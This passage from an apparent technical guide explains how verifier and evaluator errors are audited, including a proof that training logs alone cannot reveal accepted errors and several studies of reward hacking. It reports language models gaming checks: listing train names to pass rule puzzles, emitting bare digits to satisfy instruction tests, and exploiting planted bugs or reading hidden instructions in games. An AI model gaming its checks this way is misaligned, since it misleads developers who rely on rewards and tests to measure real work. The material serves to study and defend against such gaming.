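The residual estimates the trusted part's error, so wherever it is large, at least one of the two parts is probably wrong. An engineer can have the optimiser maximise the size of the residual instead of the score, then audit the inputs it finds. If the audit supports the correction, the trusted part is wrong there; otherwise the residual is. The engineer can also count how many of the optimiser's chosen candidates have a residual at the limit, ±b.

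This search would miss the thin brackets, because their residual is zero. A search for inputs on which the two evaluators disagree would find them, since the black box scores them at 4 and the combination scores them at 8. Byggmästar and colleagues used this kind of search to find errors in their models of alloys. When a verifier and a judge share the work, the disagreements are answers that the verifier accepts but the judge rates very low, and answers that the verifier rejects but the judge rates very high.

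Developers can also search a verifier for errors before any training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies fuzzing, a software-testing method that tries many unusual inputs, to find wrong answers that a verifier accepts. For example, a verifier that runs only the visible tests can accept code that doesn't do what the user asked.

### Auditing the winners and the trusted part

Audits find more errors when they concentrate on the proposals that win searches. In the bracket example, 20 random proposals have a 2% chance of including a thin bracket. For the winners of 20 separate searches, each through 100 proposals, the chance is 86%. With searches of this size, the true value has fallen only slightly from its peak, so the audit gives an early warning.

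If an audit of 20 winners finds no faults, we can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about 14%. The audit should also apply at least as much optimisation pressure as the evaluator will face in use.

The trusted part needs its own audit because nothing else in the process corrects it. More data can't repair a missing term, and a clipped residual may be too small to compensate for it. If b is 1, the lowest score the evaluator can give a thin bracket is 7, which ties it with a good bracket whose true value is 7. If developers use the trusted formula to calculate the "true" values for a test, that test can't find the formula's errors.

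A fixed audit sample can also stop representing current work as the tasks, the models or their permissions change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which raises this problem, recommends monitoring how well the score still tracks a separate measure of quality, because the average score can rise even as that relationship weakens.

### When accepted errors take over training

The need for audits is clearest when the trusted part is a verifier that supplies the reward for training a language model. *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, by Moya, Thornley and Lin, analyses this case. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), an answer earns 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. Each answer is correct (G), an accepted error (H) or rejected (N). The reward does not favour correct answers over accepted errors, because both earn 1.

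Let q be the share of accepted errors among accepted answers. For each group, let s be the average direction in which a change to the model's parameters makes that group's answers more likely (formally, the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability). If training follows the verifier's reward exactly, q grows when

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the first term leakage. It is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It increases with q because accepted errors then contribute more of the reward used in training.

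The simplest case has one answer of each kind, each with its own adjustable score. Leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, so q grows if it starts above one half. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 20% of the time, the accepted error 30% and the rejected answer 50%. Then q is 0.6, and leakage plus hack bias is +0.2. The correct answer's probability also rises at first, because both accepted answers gain probability from the rejected one. It peaks at about 28%, then falls as the accepted error displaces the correct answer.

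In a real network, answers share parameters, so the threshold can be much lower. For example, if leakage were −0.4 and hack bias were still 2q, q would grow from any starting value above 20%.

In a small simulation, Moya and colleagues varied the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start of training. At 10%, correctness improved throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. The verifier's reward rose in all three cases. A developer should therefore audit accepted answers before training begins, although the starting share alone doesn't determine the outcome. When Moya and colleagues kept it at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected answers, correctness fell early, late or not at all.

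This condition may help explain a disagreement in the literature, described in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), over whether training is robust to wrongly accepted answers or amplifies them. If the verifier's mistakes are random, the network has little to distinguish accepted errors from correct answers, so s_H is close to s_G and both terms are near zero. If the mistakes have a recognisable pattern, the two directions differ and training can learn the pattern.

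### Why the training record cannot reveal accepted errors

Moya and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to detect accepted errors if it uses only information from the verifier and the training process, such as training logs.

The proof compares two possible worlds with the same model, prompts, verifier and random choices. Every accepted answer is correct in one world, but some are wrong in the other. The two training runs draw the same first answer, which gets the same reward from the verifier and leads to the same update. This holds at each later step too, so the two records are identical. Any monitor that reads only the record must therefore raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither, and it is wrong in one of them.

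Knowing that errors exist isn't enough to identify them. Moya and colleagues compare a third world with a fourth in which every accepted answer has the opposite label. The records are again identical, so any rule that labels an accepted answer correctly in one world labels it wrongly in the other. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking the correct answers. This includes the usual KL penalty, which limits how far the model moves, whether or not it moves towards the truth.

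Monitoring can still be useful despite the proof. A person who understands the task can read an answer and see that it is wrong, which rules out some of the possible worlds. But this knowledge has to come from outside the verifier.

### Correcting training with audits

Audits supply that outside knowledge. Moya and colleagues use them to estimate which changes to the model make accepted errors more likely, then adjust the model in the opposite direction. If they audit a random quarter of accepted answers, they count each error they find four times, so the estimate is right on average.

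A correction that makes errors less likely can also make correct answers less likely, because the two share parameters. The method, projected audit correction, therefore removes any part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so if the correction lowers the probability of errors without changing the acceptance rate, it raises the probability of correct answers by the same amount.

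They tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a lookup table, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. The results table gives averages over five training runs.

| Training | Accepted | Correct |
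|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Verifier's reward only | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Projected correction, auditing every accepted answer | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, auditing a quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Plain correction, auditing every accepted answer | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Plain correction, auditing a quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% |

Without audits, the reward became almost perfect while correctness fell almost to zero. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers worked almost as well as auditing all of them, and took 72 audits per run instead of 293. The projection made training faster but didn't improve the final result. With full auditing, correctness after five of the 20 rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

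The theorem behind the method assumes that the verifier and prompts stay fixed, training follows the exact gradient, the audits are always right and cover every accepted error the model produces, and the correction stays strong enough throughout. The experiment relaxed some of these assumptions by using sampled answers and partial audits. But its task was small and had perfect labels, and the researchers had already taught the model to copy the hint.

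Moya and colleagues also assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but rules for matching mathematical answers often reject correct ones. Suppose that before training, 30% of a model's answers are correct and accepted, 20% are wrong but accepted, and 15% are correct but rejected. After training, these shares might be 40%, 10% and 0%. The verifier still accepts 50% of answers, and accepted errors have halved, but the total share of correct answers has fallen from 45% to 40%. An audit of accepted answers alone would miss this loss, so some audits should cover rejected answers.

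### Exact checkers that cover only part of the task

A verifier can apply its test perfectly and still accept errors, because the test covers only part of the task. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of trains, some labelled eastbound and some westbound, and has to state a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier tests whether the rule gives every listed train the right label. Some models passed by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of stating a general rule.

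To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars, kept their colours and other properties the same, and checked the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. The table shows how many of the 250 answers at each level passed the first check but failed the second.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
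| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 1 | 23 | 59 |
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 147 | 184 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort and 32 at medium effort, so more computation when answering also increased the number of shortcuts. Some answers made the list look like a rule by referring to particular cars. None of the models presumably trained without verifiable rewards took any shortcuts. Two of the three open OLMo models trained with verifiable rewards also took none, so such training doesn't always lead to shortcuts.

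A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, one with the ordinary verifier as its reward and one with the renaming check. When the ordinary verifier was the reward, the scores from the two checks began to differ at around step 250 and were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale after 500 steps. The scores stayed together when the renaming check was the reward. The study covers one kind of puzzle, and its commercial models date from 2025 or earlier.

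Renaming is a useful audit because a program can do it for every answer. It needs no human labels because it checks a property that any correct answer must have. The audit is still incomplete, because an answer that describes each eastbound train by its exact combination of colours and lengths would pass without capturing a general rule.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found a similar gap in tests of instruction following. Each test adds a requirement to an ordinary request, and code checks only that requirement. When DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, its output was little more than five digits, and it passed. Language-model judges gave this output 2 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the requirement.

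Training on such checks made the problem worse. Across five model set-ups, the average score for meeting requirements rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model had met the requirements before training, so the decline wasn't limited to newly passed tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, which graded quality, is itself a learned judge, but it played no part in the training reward.

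Yoon and colleagues first tried to repair the reward by adding a bonus that increased with the probability the original model assigned to the answer given only the request. One model then learned to write long, repetitive text, which is very predictable. Its answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

The second repair limited the bonus to a range, from the probability of the original model's answer to the full prompt up to the probability of its answer to the request alone. An answer above this range gets no bonus, even if it meets the requirements. This kept average quality at 4.59 and raised the requirements score to 34.64, an increase about 43% as large as the one from training on the checks alone. Limiting the added term made it much harder to exploit, as clipping does for a residual.

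### Measuring exploitation with planted shortcuts

Audits of real tasks can't show how many faults they missed, because nobody knows the total. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by planting the faults. They add a simulated file system to text games such as Wordle and Battleship, with shortcuts such as a file containing the solution or a bug in the game's code. Software records each time a model uses one.

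Across 12 models and 21 games, they report an average hack rate of 17.2% and an average hack-free win rate of 52.1%. The hack rate is the share of runs in which the model used a shortcut at least once. In the main comparison, each run is three games in a row. The hack-free win rate is the share of shortcut-free games that the model won.

How often a model used a shortcut depended heavily on the kind of shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exploited bugs in 36% of runs but never read its opponent's hidden instructions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited bugs in 8% of runs and read the instructions in 34.3%. Testing a model with one kind of planted shortcut is therefore a poor guide to how often it will use other kinds. Most models used shortcuts more often as the games got harder. Explicitly banning shortcuts made them less common but didn't eliminate them.

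Each model had only 25 runs with planted bugs, so a rate of 28% means seven runs. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also open a file while exploring or trigger a bug by accident. And if a model takes shortcuts mainly in hard games, its hack-free win rate is inflated because the remaining games are easier.

Developers can use the same idea to test their own audits. They could weaken a copy of the verifier in 20 known ways, train a model against it, and count how many of the weaknesses the model exploits also turn up in the audit. If the audit catches only half of them, it probably also misses many weaknesses the developers didn't introduce on purpose.

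### From symptoms to repairs

Developers usually respond to a bad test result by retraining on new labels, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that repeated retraining on human feedback only slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time. New labels also can't correct a fixed formula, so the developer should identify the faulty part before choosing a repair.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
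|---|---|---|
| The trusted part alone makes the same bad choices as the combination, even on familiar kinds of input | Wrong trusted part | Correct the formula or rule, refit the residual and work out B again |
| The residual is often at its limit, and audits support the correction | Wrong trusted part | Add the missing effect to the trusted part, or raise b if the larger worst-case loss is acceptable |
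| The trusted part alone chooses well, but the combination chooses worse as pressure rises | Residual too free | Lower b, fade the residual away from the data, or train it on audited winners |
| Errors are small on random test points, but the trusted part fails in a held-out region | Knowledge used outside its range | Let the trusted part act only where it holds, or keep the optimiser out of the region |
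| The verifier accepts more answers while audited quality falls | Incomplete checker | Add a check for the missing requirement, and audit accepted answers during training |
| Winners score too high but are still the best candidates | Optimiser's curse | Keep the choice and lower the estimate of its value |
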